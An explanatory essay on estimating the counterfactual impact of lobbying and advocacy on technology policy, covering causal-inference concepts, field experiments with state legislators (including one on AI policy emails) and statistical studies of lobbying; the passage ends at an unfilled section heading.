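# Measuring the counterfactual impact of efforts to influence technology policy

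## What it means for a policy effort to make a difference

Foundations, companies and campaign groups try to influence technology policy by paying for research and advertising, hiring lobbyists, funding fellowships that place specialists in government offices, and campaigning for or against particular bills. The counterfactual impact of such an effort is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a bill would have passed anyway, a campaign for it had no impact on its passage, even if the campaigners worked hard and the bill's sponsor thanked them.

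Any estimate of counterfactual impact depends on the baseline probability, the chance that the legislature would have adopted the policy without the effort. Evaluators can't look this probability up, so they estimate it using experiments, statistics, case histories, interviews and forecasts.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians express the idea with potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, starts from a unit, u, which can be a pupil, a town or a bill in one legislature. The unit has two potential outcomes: Y_t(u), its outcome if it receives the treatment, and Y_c(u), its outcome if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is

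Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

If the treatment is a campaign, the outcome can be coded as 1 if the bill becomes law by a stated date and 0 if it does not. The campaign's effect on the bill is then 1 if the bill passed and would otherwise have failed, 0 if the result would have been the same either way, and −1 if the campaign caused the bill to fail.

Only one of the two outcomes happens. A pupil who spends the year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend it on the old one, so nobody can observe the new course's effect on that pupil. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and described two ways around it. One is to assume that the thing being tested stays the same between trials. People make this assumption when they flick a light switch on and off and conclude that it controls the light. The assumption suits a legislature poorly, because once its members have voted on a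 bill after a campaign, nobody can return them to their earlier state and repeat the vote without the campaign.

The other way is to estimate the average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one, by comparing the mean outcome of units that got the treatment with that of units that did not. This works well if the treatment was assigned at random. However, a researcher who finds four extra laws per hundred campaigns still cannot tell which four would have failed without a campaign.

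Holland also points out that an effect is always relative to some alternative, which matters a good deal for donors. "Without the effort" might mean no campaign at all, or the same campaign minus one donor, whose share the other donors would have covered. For the same money and the same bill, the first comparison can give a large number and the second a number close to zero. An impact figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the alternative.

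### From money to effect

A theory of change is the stated chain of steps by which an effort should lead to an outcome. For legislation, the chain runs from money to activity, access, legal text, adoption, enforcement and an effect in the world. For example, a bill might require companies to report data breaches. A foundation's grant pays for two analysts, who write briefings and ask for meetings. A committee aide agrees to see them and later copies their definition of a breach into the draft. The legislature passes the bill, a regulator fines companies that hide breaches, and companies begin to protect their customers' data better.

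Each link has its own counterfactual. The aide might have found the same definition in another country's law, and the companies might have improved their security anyway because their insurers insisted on it.

An effort can also succeed at one link and fail at the next. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt gave examples from American politics in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011. Supporters of cap and trade, a scheme that limits carbon emissions and lets companies trade permits to emit, campaigned for more than a decade. They had a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, a wide range of well-funded environmental groups united behind one strategy, and substantial support from large businesses, but the legislation never reached the Senate floor. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 passed with support from both parties, then was gradually undone over the following years. Airline deregulation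 survived strong early opposition. Teles and Schmitt chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and none concerns digital technology, but they show that success at one link is weak evidence of success at the next.

### A campaign that moves a bill from 30% to 34%

Suppose the breach-reporting bill has a 30% chance of passing without a campaign and a 34% chance with one. The campaign goes ahead and the bill passes. How likely is it that the campaign made the difference?

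It is tempting to answer 100%, because the bill passed, or 4%, because that is what the campaign added. Neither is right. Imagine 100 copies of the same legislative session. Without the campaign the bill passes in 30 of them, and with the campaign it passes in 34. Assume that the campaign never hurts, meaning that in no copy does the bill fail with the campaign when it would have passed without it. Then the 34 successes are the original 30 plus 4 that the campaign won. The real session is one of those 34, so the chance that the campaign made the difference is

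0.04 / 0.34 ≈ 0.12, or about 12%.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity: the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Their proof of the formula assumes that the campaign never hurts and that there is no confounding, so that 30% is the chance this bill had without a campaign, not the pass rate of other, less promising bills.

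Campaigns sometimes backfire. A loud campaign may win over undecided members but also harden a party leader against the bill, and which effect decides the vote may depend on small accidents. If the campaign can backfire, 12% is the lowest value consistent with the figures, and the highest is 100%. The table shows how the same 30% and 34% can arise.

| Out of 100 sessions | Campaign never hurts | Campaign sometimes backfires | Campaign backfires as often as the figures allow |
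|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes with or without the campaign | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Bill passes only with the campaign | 4 | 14 | 34 |
| Bill passes only without the campaign | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Bill fails with or without the campaign | 66 | 56 | 36 |
| Chance that the campaign made the difference, if the bill passed | 12% | 41% | 100% |

The net gain is four sessions in every column, or four percentage points. A donor deciding whether to pay for another campaign of this kind needs that figure, but it doesn't establish whether the campaign caused last year's law. Without further evidence, the probability that it did could be anywhere from 12% up.

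The two questions can have opposite answers, as a numerical example in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) shows. Adapted to campaigns, the example supposes that a campaign raises the chance of passage from 10% to 40% for half of all bills and lowers it from 80% to 10% for the other half. The overall pass rate falls from 45% to 25%, so the campaigns hurt their own cause overall. Yet at least 60% of the bills that pass after a campaign would have failed without one, so a group with this record could truthfully credit itself with most of its victories.

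Some American courts have used the same arithmetic in cases about illness. To show that a product more probably than not caused a plaintiff's disease, they have required evidence that it at least doubled the risk, because a doubled risk puts the probability of necessity at 50% or more. By that standard, a campaign would have to raise the bill's chances from 30% to at least 60%, which very few campaigners could plausibly claim to have done.

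The result is also sensitive to the baseline. The 12% falls to 6% if the bill's true chance of passing without the campaign was 32%, and rises to 24% if it was 26%. Few people can estimate a bill's chances precisely enough to tell those two baselines apart. The result also changes if the goal is an enforced law rather than just a passed one. If there is an even chance that the regulator will enforce the law, the campaign's four-point increase in the chance of passage becomes a two-point increase in the chance of an enforced law.

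### Why policy is harder to evaluate than a service

The effects of some services are easy to attribute. If households spend less time fetching water after a project brings it to their village, the *Magenta Book*, the UK government's evaluation guide for central departments, allows an evaluator to credit the project with the time saved, provided that nothing else would have changed it. The effect of a job-training scheme is harder to isolate, but an evaluator can compare its hundreds of trainees with similar people who did not enrol.

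National legislatures take up few technology bills of any one kind, and those few differ in their sponsors, timing and content, so an average over them may describe none of them well.

A bill can result from the work of many organisations. American health care reform in 2010 followed decades of work by universities, think tanks, grassroots groups and business roundtables, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Teles and Schmitt doubt that anyone could isolate what a single organisation added. Unlike a food bank, whose benefits mostly stay with the people it feeds, a policy group often produces research that helps another group win.

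Opponents also respond, and a rival lobby can copy a tactic within months. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once an effective way to show mass support, but according to Teles and Schmitt it became nearly useless when everyone did it. Lawsuits by public-interest groups in the 1970s also lost force as their targets built organisations to fight back. Even an accurate estimate of what a tactic achieved ten years ago may therefore no longer apply.

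Policy efforts can take years to show results. The 2010 repeal of the American military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy followed years of persuasion and litigation during which little seemed to happen. A three-year grant review in the middle of that period would probably have recorded a failure.

Much of the activity is also hidden. A conversation between a lobbyist and an aide may leave no public record. Animal Ask, a research group in the animal advocacy movement that reviewed the academic literature on lobbying, notes that when a group keeps a reform off the agenda, researchers have almost nothing to observe.

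Simple comparisons go wrong mainly because groups tend to lobby when they expect to win. Suppose campaigners choose bills that have a 30% chance of passing without them and leave alone bills that have a 10% chance. An analyst who compares pass rates will find 34% with campaigns and 10% without, and will conclude from the formula above that campaigns made the difference in 71% of the successes. The true figure is still 12%, and the rest of the apparent effect comes from campaigners choosing bills that were already more likely to pass.

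Researchers disagree about how far these problems can be overcome. Animal Ask found only one study that isolated the counterfactual impact of lobbying, on a single issue in a single setting, and advised against using published success rates in models at all. It considered expert judgement and panels of proven forecasters more promising. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner has compared the study of lobbying to climate science, in which researchers can understand the general dynamics but cannot forecast a particular day's weather. By contrast, *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), a survey of newer research in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, describes three ways lobbying has an effect: exchanges of money for access and influence, information that changes policymakers' positions, and the mobilisation of citizens or coalitions. These positions are closer than they seem, because good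 evidence that lobbying often works is compatible with knowing almost nothing about whether a particular campaign changed a particular bill.

### Attribution, contribution and overdetermination

Attribution means assigning an outcome, or a measured share of it, to one cause. A contribution claim is only that an effort was one of several causes that together produced the outcome. *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), a study for Britain's former Department for International Development (DFID), argues that most development programmes contribute to outcomes as part of a "causal package". It uses the example of smoking, which causes lung cancer in combination with genetic and environmental factors, although other combinations of factors can cause the disease without smoking.

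The study applies this to an advocacy campaign that aims to change a government's budget. The evaluator asks whether the campaign and the surrounding circumstances together produced the change, whether they were enough to produce it, and whether the circumstances would have been enough without the campaign. The third question is the counterfactual one. An evaluator who skips it can write a contribution claim for almost any group that was active at the time, which is one reason such claims are so common and hard to refute.

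The counterfactual question can have an odd answer, though, when an outcome is overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of several assassins shooting a victim at the same moment. In politics, two industry associations might each control enough votes to pass the breach-reporting bill. If either one were absent, the bill would still pass, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, even though the bill would fail if both were absent.

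In what philosophers call pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome before a second cause, which would also have produced it, can act. Suppose one foundation pays for the campaign that gets a law passed, and another, which would otherwise have paid, sees this and keeps its money. The law came about through the first foundation's grant, but it would have passed without that grant. The grant instead changed how the second foundation spent its budget. Displacement has the same structure. It occurs when a person placed in a government job takes a post that someone else would have filled.

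The counterfactual impacts of the groups behind a law need not add up to 100%. If two groups each did enough to pass the law alone, each has zero counterfactual impact, because the other's work would have been enough. If the law could not have passed without the support of each of three groups, all three can claim full credit for it. Cost-effectiveness modellers have formulas for dividing the credit in such cases, but these only apply a rule and add no new facts about what happened.

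Efforts that only shift the odds of an outcome are awkward to describe as causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis counted an event as a cause when the outcome would have been much less likely without it. A campaign that raises a bill's chance of passing from 30% to 34% arguably fails that test, but it may still be well worth the money if the law matters enough. Funders therefore have good reason to ask how much an effort changed the probability of an outcome, rather than whether it caused the outcome.

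### Effects that are easy to miss

A list of laws passed leaves out much of what policy efforts do, because many of them, especially those by companies, aim to prevent change. The baseline matters for these efforts too. Suppose an opposing lobby cuts a bill's chances from 34% to 30%, and the bill fails. If the lobbying never backfires, the chance that it made the difference is 0.04/0.70, or about 6%. The shift is the same four points as before, but most bills fail anyway, so a failure is weaker evidence that the lobbying made the difference. Animal Ask suspects that this explains part of the apparent strength of lobbying for the status quo.

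Policy efforts can also change a law's content or timing without determining whether it passes. A lobby may win an exemption for small firms in the breach-reporting bill, or a longer deadline for reports. A campaign may get a law passed sooner. If the legislature would have passed the same bill three years later, the campaign's impact is three additional years of the law, and an evaluator who credits the campaign with the law's whole lifetime overstates its impact many times over. The outcome in the potential-outcomes formula therefore needs a date.

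Teles and Schmitt warn that an early, quiet success may mobilise opponents and make later change harder, and that a small reform can persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem. A defeat can also have delayed benefits. By their account, the failed campaign for the Equal Rights Amendment to the American constitution led to court decisions that achieved much of what its supporters wanted. In some of these cases, an evaluator who looks only at the vote would mistake a harmful effort for a helpful one, or the reverse.

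### Which evidence answers which question

DFID's study advises evaluators to settle the question before choosing a method. Experiments and statistical comparisons are suited to measuring the size of an effect when there are enough similar cases. There usually are not enough for a single law. In that situation, the *Magenta Book* recommends methods that test a theory of change against the evidence and rival explanations, but notes that these seldom produce a single number for impact.

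| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Experiments on policymakers | Does a particular message, meeting or request change what officials do, on average? |
| Statistical studies | Across many bills, firms or legislators, do outcomes shift with lobbying or money after the researcher allows for other differences? |
| Process tracing | In one case, which explanation makes the evidence about the steps most probable, as measured by likelihood ratios? |
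| Contribution analysis | Did the effort play a part in the outcome, and alongside which other causes? |
| Testimony | What do the people involved believe moved the decision? |
| Career tracking | Where do people who went through a programme work years later, compared with similar people who did not? |
| Cost-effectiveness models | If the assumed probabilities and values are right, how much change does a given sum buy? |

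## Randomised experiments on policymakers

Groups tend to lobby where they expect to win, so researchers can isolate the effect of lobbying by choosing the targets at random. If a randomly chosen half of a legislature receives a briefing, the two halves will on average be alike in party, ideology and everything else, so a later difference too large to be due to chance probably comes from the briefing.

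Researchers find a group that already plans to lobby and persuade it to choose the recipients at random. They can randomise legislators, their offices, or pairs of a legislator and a bill. With pairs, the same legislator might hear about four bills but not about twelve others. This helps because some legislators put their names to many bills and others to very few. Researchers can also randomise towns if each town sets its own policy.

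Some legislators selected by the draw will refuse to meet. Suppose a lobbyist is given 100 names and 80 agree. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone the draw selected with everyone it did not, whether or not the meetings took place. Comparing only the 80 with the control group would be misleading, because the 20 who refused were probably less sympathetic from the start. If 30 of the 100 selected legislators cosponsor the bill (publicly add their names to it) and 26 of 100 in the control group do, the effect is four percentage points. Dividing by 0.8, the share who agreed to meet, gives five points as the effect of a meeting on those who accept one, provided that the invitation alone changes nothing. A campaign planning its budget usually needs the four-point figure, since it can't make anyone meet.

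### Four experiments with lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) report four experiments with three lobbyists in two unnamed American state legislatures. They detected no effect of the lobbyists in any of the experiments.

The first experiment took place in a southern legislature with few staff, low salaries and sessions of about four months. The lobbyist, an unpaid enthusiast and disabled veteran, had once interned there and had interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He was randomly assigned 24 legislators and, for each, four of 16 bills on veterans' affairs. He briefed 22 of the 24 in person, and the researchers then counted cosponsorships.

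The other three experiments took place in a northern legislature that sits all year. A private college's in-house lobbyist lobbied for two budget items, aid for graduate students and building grants for private colleges. Legislators cannot cosponsor a line in a budget, so the researchers counted tweets in support. The lobbyist emailed every legislator to ask for a tweet but sent a one-page research report only to a randomly selected group. He repeated the experiment the next year and added a paper copy of the report. These two experiments measured the effect of adding expertise to a request for support. In the last experiment, the president of a colleges' trade association emailed randomly selected legislators about student aid and did not email the control group.

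| Experiment | Legislators | Support in control group | Support when lobbied | Estimated effect, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, March 2016 | 81 | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| College funding, May 2016 | 210 | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| College funding, January 2017 | 206 | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
| Student aid, March 2018 | 196 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

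All the estimates are intention-to-treat effects. A range of about two standard errors on either side of an estimate usually contains the true effect. For the veterans' bills, this range is about −5 to +3 points, so the advocate may have won a few cosponsors, but an effect of ten points is very unlikely. In the student aid experiment, nobody in either group tweeted, but this doesn't rule out a small effect, because zero out of 96 lobbied legislators is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

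Sending the college's report in both years didn't help either. Legislators who received it twice supported the college's budget items 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for those who never received it. Some legislators had certainly seen the emails, since two staffers replied that their legislator had publicised support.

### The same information from a staffer

In another arm of the veterans' experiment, a staffer working for the legislature's Veterans' Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of members, was assigned to give the same information to 29 other legislators and met 25 of them. Legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills on the staffer's list, compared with 16.3% in the control group. Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can change legislators' positions, but that legislators are wary of it when it comes from a lobbyist.

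Most of the gap arose because the draw happened to put two already popular bills on the staffer's list unusually often. Suppose that 60% of legislators cosponsor a popular bill and 10% cosponsor an ordinary one, regardless of what they are told. If popular bills make up a quarter of the staffer's briefings but a tenth of the control group's bills, the cosponsorship rate will be 22.5% for the staffer and 15% for the control group. The briefings will appear to raise cosponsorship by 7.5 percentage points even though they had no effect.

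The remedy is to compare legislators on the same bill and then average over the bills. When Camp and colleagues did this with a regression, the staffer's effect fell to 4.0 points (standard error 3.1). The plausible range is about −2 to +10, and chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in five. *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer's 2018 doctoral dissertation, analyses the same experiment slightly differently and reports a raw gap of 16.7 points that shrinks to 4.4 (standard error 3.7).

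The staffer also did not clearly outperform the advocate. Their estimates differ by 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.7 assuming the two are independent, so this experiment alone cannot establish that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists.

Zelizer had run a similar experiment in the same legislature the year before, without a lobbyist, and it gives better evidence that the staffer mattered. Each of 76 legislators received briefings on four of 16 veterans' bills, with a one-page report on what each bill would change, why and at what cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The adjustment for bills and legislators made little difference here, giving an effect of 5.0 percentage points with a standard error of 1.7. In an interview on the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), Zelizer described the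 effect as one new cosponsor for every 20 legislators briefed. The gains came mainly from legislators who had often backed the same sponsor's other bills, so the briefings seem to have prompted likely supporters to sign on more than they changed sceptics' minds.

### Calls, polls and dinners

Constituents may be more persuasive than lobbyists. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a review for the education campaign group 50CAN, describes two experiments by the political scientist Daniel Bergan. In the first, published in 2009, a coalition for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire randomly chose which of 120 state legislators its supporters would email. The emails raised support in two pivotal votes, and Bergan called the effect large.

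The second experiment, with Richard Cole, covered 148 Michigan legislators and an anti-bullying bill. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill and immediately connected those who agreed to help to their legislator's office. According to LSE's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015), legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill in the final vote. They were assigned 22, 33 or 65 calls, but Magee reports that the larger numbers had no greater effect. Bergan and Cole suggest that on an obscure issue, legislators take any calls as a sign that voters care.

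According to Camp and colleagues, Alan Yan (2020) found in an experiment that a call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but found some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them.

Polling data on constituents' opinions can also influence how legislators vote. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in 2008 and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators voted much more in line with local opinion than the rest did. However, Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in another field experiment that most state legislators were not interested in learning what the public thought. A campaign with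 a favourable poll may therefore need to give the results to legislators directly, and a poll is useful only to a campaign that the district agrees with.

The largest effect of professional lobbying comes from an experiment in California. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided all the state's legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group for a meeting at the Capitol, invited another to a local restaurant and did not contact the third. At both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked for a social media post supporting a policy. Their Good Authority article, *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, reports that the restaurant group's rate of support for the policy was over 25 percentage points higher than that of either other group. Office meetings produced no such gain, which fits the null results of Camp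 and colleagues.

Camp and colleagues, however, give the California effect as 12 points. One figure might be the intention-to-treat effect and the other the effect on people who came to dinner. That would mean only about half of those invited came, but the researchers describe acceptance as quite high. Until someone reconciles the figures, the size of the effect is uncertain by a factor of two. One of the four researchers is also a partner in a lobbying firm.

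### Donors and access

Lobbyists need a meeting before they can persuade a policymaker. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) tested whether donors get better meetings. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, wanted support for a bill to ban a chemical. It recruited about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns in each of 191 congressional districts, then emailed each representative's office to request a meeting. The researchers grouped the offices into 64 sets with similar representatives, nearly all containing three offices, and picked one office from each set at random. The emails to these offices described the visitors as local campaign donors, while the others called them local constituents. The emails were otherwise the same, and the visitors were donors in both cases.

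The label made little difference to whether a group got a meeting, which happened for 48.4% of those labelled as donors and 43.3% of those labelled as constituents. It made more difference to who attended. The member of Congress or the chief of staff met the group in 8 of the 64 offices (12.5%) where it was labelled as donors, and in 3 of the 127 (2.4%) where it was labelled as constituents. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006), but its exact size is uncertain because there were so few of these meetings. For meetings with the member in person, the figures were 7.8% and 2.4%, and the evidence of a difference was weaker (p = 0.07).

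Earlier laboratory studies had suggested the opposite. Michelle Chin and colleagues asked 69 congressional schedulers and senior staffers to fill in a mock diary, and requests from political action committees, which raise and give campaign money, did no better than other requests. The results may differ because donors seeking real meetings are not comparable to committees seeking imaginary ones, but staff may also be reluctant to show researchers that money matters.

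The experiment did not show that better access produced more support. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the email. Kalla and Broockman consider nine too few to show anything about how access affects support. The experiment also tested the word "donors", not an actual donation, and an office may have read the word as a sign of a serious, well-organised group.

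### An experiment on AI policy

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a faulty facial recognition match. Others gave expert information with fact sheets, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. The researchers also varied whether an email stressed technological competition or ethics.

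They then counted link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either works better. Emails about ethics and emails about competition did equally well. These increases are relative, so a rise of 34% could mean going from 3% of offices to 4%, or from 30% to 40%, and the value of an email campaign depends heavily on which it is.

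The experiment also measured attention, through clicks, and did not test whether anyone changed position on an AI bill. Yet *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, the researchers' 2024 summary for the London School of Economics, describes the stories as just as persuasive as expert information. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet legislated on AI and in legislatures with more staff and money, so the legislatures most in need of help were among the harder ones to reach.

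Conditions have changed since then. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* counts 1,346 AI bills introduced across 48 states in 2026 alone, so an email about AI now competes with many others. Party may also matter more. *How new issues become polarized* (2025), which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, begins by observing that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan but that later events have put this in doubt. Almost no legislator wants to appear hostile to veterans, the subject of Zelizer's briefings, but a neutral one-page report may do less for a bill that one party has decided to oppose.

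### From public positions to laws

Most of these experiments measured a public gesture, such as cosponsoring a bill. More cosponsors may help a bill, but in Zelizer's first experiment only six of the 16 bills reached the floor, and only one of those six attracted any opposing votes. One of his examples, a bill to stop military training courses from using up students' scholarship entitlement, was pro-student and pro-military. It failed because it cost money, and another five cosponsors would probably not have saved it.

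Even an effect on votes is hard to convert into an effect on laws. Suppose that constituents' calls add 12 points to each legislator's chance of voting yes, as in Michigan, and that a campaign arranges calls to all 100 members of a chamber in which 51 votes pass a bill. If a bill had 45 expected votes, the calls would raise that to 57, and it would probably pass. A bill with 30 would go to 42 and probably still fail, and one with 60 would have passed anyway. The same average effect on legislators can therefore change the outcome or leave it unchanged, depending on how many votes the bill would have had without the calls. The calculation also assumes that the bill's opponents make no calls.

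The samples often leave out the most powerful people. Camp and colleagues omitted party leaders from the college funding experiments because the lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of random assignment, and they omitted leaders and holders of key committee posts from the student aid experiment. Zelizer left out party leaders and the chair of the caucus. If lobbying works mainly by persuading the few people who decide which bills get a vote, an experiment on the remaining members will miss that effect.

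An email or a 15-minute talk is also only a small part of what a well-funded campaign does over several years. The lobbyists in the four experiments approached legislators when the bills were largely in final form, and Camp and colleagues accept that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while someone is still drafting the text. Null results on cosponsorship are therefore weak evidence against a theory of change in which an analyst gives a committee aide a definition to use in a draft bill.

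Legislators also talk to one another. If a briefed legislator passes the information to an unbriefed colleague, the control group has partly received the treatment and the estimated effect is too small. Most members of the legislature Zelizer studied shared office suites, so he tested for this leakage by checking whether briefings also affected the officemates of briefed legislators. Across his two briefing experiments combined, a briefing raised cosponsorship by 4.5 points among those who received it and by 3.5 points among their officemates. Zelizer later put the officemate effect at about 60% of the direct effect. However, the evidence for an officemate effect comes almost entirely from 2016, and the estimate from the 2015 data alone is zero. If the leakage is real, each briefing has a larger total effect than a simple comparison of briefed and unbriefed legislators would suggest.

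Researchers can measure effects on policy itself when there are many governments to randomise. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. Reminder letters are cheap and face little opposition, so most other policy changes are probably harder to bring about.

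Researchers can also randomise whole communities. A team led by Alexander Wagenaar randomised 15 communities in rural Minnesota and Wisconsin, and organisers campaigned there for two and a half years against the sale of alcohol to young people. Magee reports that local institutions changed their practices and that bars and shops became less willing to serve young people. In a later trial with five communities in and around the Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 points. These trials found changes in behaviour rather than just statements of support, but chance can strongly affect the results of a trial with only five communities. This design can't be used for a national AI law, because there is only one legislature.

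### Does the staffer result support placing experts inside government?

The experiments described here lend only modest support to paying for specialists to work in government, although funders who do so might see the staffer's success as support for their approach. The idea behind the approach is still reasonable. Rutgers (2024), outlining a research project on scientifically trained legislators, suggests that people already inside government may be the most influential carriers of evidence because they have relationships and routine access. Transformer argues for independent AI expertise within Congress, partly to reduce its dependence on industry briefings.

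Zelizer himself was the only staffer. He had approached the legislature as a doctoral student, offered to work for the Veterans' Caucus as an unpaid intern and delivered the briefings himself. He was also the staffer in the 2016 experiment, so the two years do not provide two independent tests of staff in general. Nothing suggests that he favoured some bills improperly, and he briefed on bills chosen at random. But he knew the purpose of the study, and he may have been better at briefing than the veteran with the television show. With only one person in each role, nobody can tell whether legislators responded to the role or to the person.

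His neutrality may also have mattered. He told legislators that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills, and he did not always help the sponsors. He pointed out a drafting error in one bill, and legislators who heard about it were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer warns against reading much into a single bill that he singled out afterwards, but the result suggests that legislators listened to the content and did not treat a briefing as a request for support. If they trust a staffer because he is neutral, a funder who places staffers to advance a particular bill may weaken the trust that made the placement attractive.

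A briefing is also a much smaller intervention than a placement. Zelizer compared legislators who received a briefing with those who did not, on matters where no lobbyist was active and the legislature had no committee of its own. A funded specialist joins an office that would otherwise have hired somebody else, who would also have written briefings. None of these experiments compares the specialist with that other hire, which is the relevant comparison. A direct test would randomly assign specialists among offices that had all asked for one, then compare what the offices put into bills over the following years.

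## Statistical studies of lobbying and campaign money

Researchers can rarely assign lobbyists or specialists at random, but they can use public records. American lobbyists must register, name their clients and report their fees, and political committees must report what they spend for and against candidates. Researchers can then compare bills that groups lobbied on with bills they ignored, or candidates who had outside money behind them with candidates who did not. These comparisons cover far more cases than any experiment, but the reasons groups lobby or spend where they do also affect the outcomes.

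### Why lobbied and unlobbied bills differ

Groups tend to lobby where they are likely to win, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is, but they also spend heavily when they are in danger of losing. A company that hires ten lobbyists because a committee is about to regulate it may still lose, and an analyst who sees high spending followed by defeat may conclude that the lobbying was useless. Because these two biases run in opposite directions, analysts cannot correct a raw comparison just by lowering the estimated effect.

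Supporters and opponents of a bill also lobby at the same time, so their effects can cancel out. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing without any lobbying, a campaign for it adds 10 percentage points and a campaign against it subtracts 10. With both campaigns, the chance is still 30%. An analyst who compares such bills with bills that nobody lobbied on will find no effect, although the chance would have been 20% without the supporters' campaign and 40% without the opponents' campaign.

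Lobbying to defend existing law is even harder to find in the records. If a company persuades a committee chair not to schedule a hearing, the records show only that the bill died.

John de Figueiredo and Brian Richter reviewed this literature in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014). They stress that organisations tend to lobby where success is likely, that data are missing on things that affect both lobbying and outcomes, and that most organisations' lobbying changes little from year to year. A natural remedy is to compare the same firm in years of heavy and light lobbying, but few firms' lobbying varies enough to allow this. They conclude that lobbying can be valuable in some contexts, but that its success depends heavily on timing, targets and tactics.

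The choice of what to study adds another bias. The political scientist David Lowery argued in 2013 that researchers concentrate on large, controversial issues, where public opinion most limits lobbyists' influence, while most proposals attract little or no lobbying. Paul Burstein and April Linton (2002) reviewed 53 articles from leading journals and found that political organisations had a statistically significant effect on policy in roughly half of the estimates and an important one in about a fifth. Significant results are easier to publish, so the true shares may be lower. Animal Ask advises against putting published success rates into models because of weaknesses like these.

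### A random sample of issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues avoided a bias toward famous cases by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists what they had recently been working on. This gave them 98 issues, and they followed each one for four years through interviews and public records.

Policy had not changed at all by the end on about six in ten of the issues. A side's resources did not correlate significantly with whether it got what it wanted. A much richer side tended to win, but such mismatches were uncommon because coalitions usually contained both rich and poor groups. Support from senior officials, such as congressional leaders or the president, mattered more than money.

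Money may still affect outcomes despite the missing correlation. If each side raises money until it roughly matches the other, spending will not predict the winner, yet a side that stopped spending might lose. The study provides good evidence of how often lobbyists succeed and a useful baseline for anyone trying to change the law, but it does not estimate what would have happened if one of the groups had stayed out.

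### Using events that lobbyists did not choose

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes who gets a treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen used one in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012). Many lobbyists once worked for a senator. When that senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a connection but keeps their skills, experience and knowledge of procedure.

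The researchers compared lobbyists' revenue before and after such departures with that of other lobbyists over the same period. Revenue fell immediately by 24% and stayed lower for a long time. The fall was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees.

This is strong evidence that clients pay for connections, but weaker evidence that the connections change laws. Clients may overestimate how much access influences legislation, or may want early news of a committee's plans.

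Rebecca Goldstein and Hye Young You came closer to policy in *Cities as Lobbyists* (2017) by studying earmarks, the sums that legislators reserve for particular local projects. Some American cities have a direct flight to Washington, which makes lobbying cheaper. If flights affect earmarks only through lobbying, a researcher can use the extra lobbying in cities with flights to estimate its effect. Goldstein and You found that a 10% increase in lobbying spending raised earmarks by about 10%. The average city spent roughly $20,000 on lobbying and received about $1 million in earmarks, so an extra $2,000 brought in about $100,000. The assumption about flights may not hold, though, because a member of Congress who can fly directly to a city may visit more often and know its needs better.

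Earmarks are also unusually easy to lobby for. A legislator can add money for one city without much opposition, whereas a law on AI safety has organised opponents.

### A small change in a bill's chances

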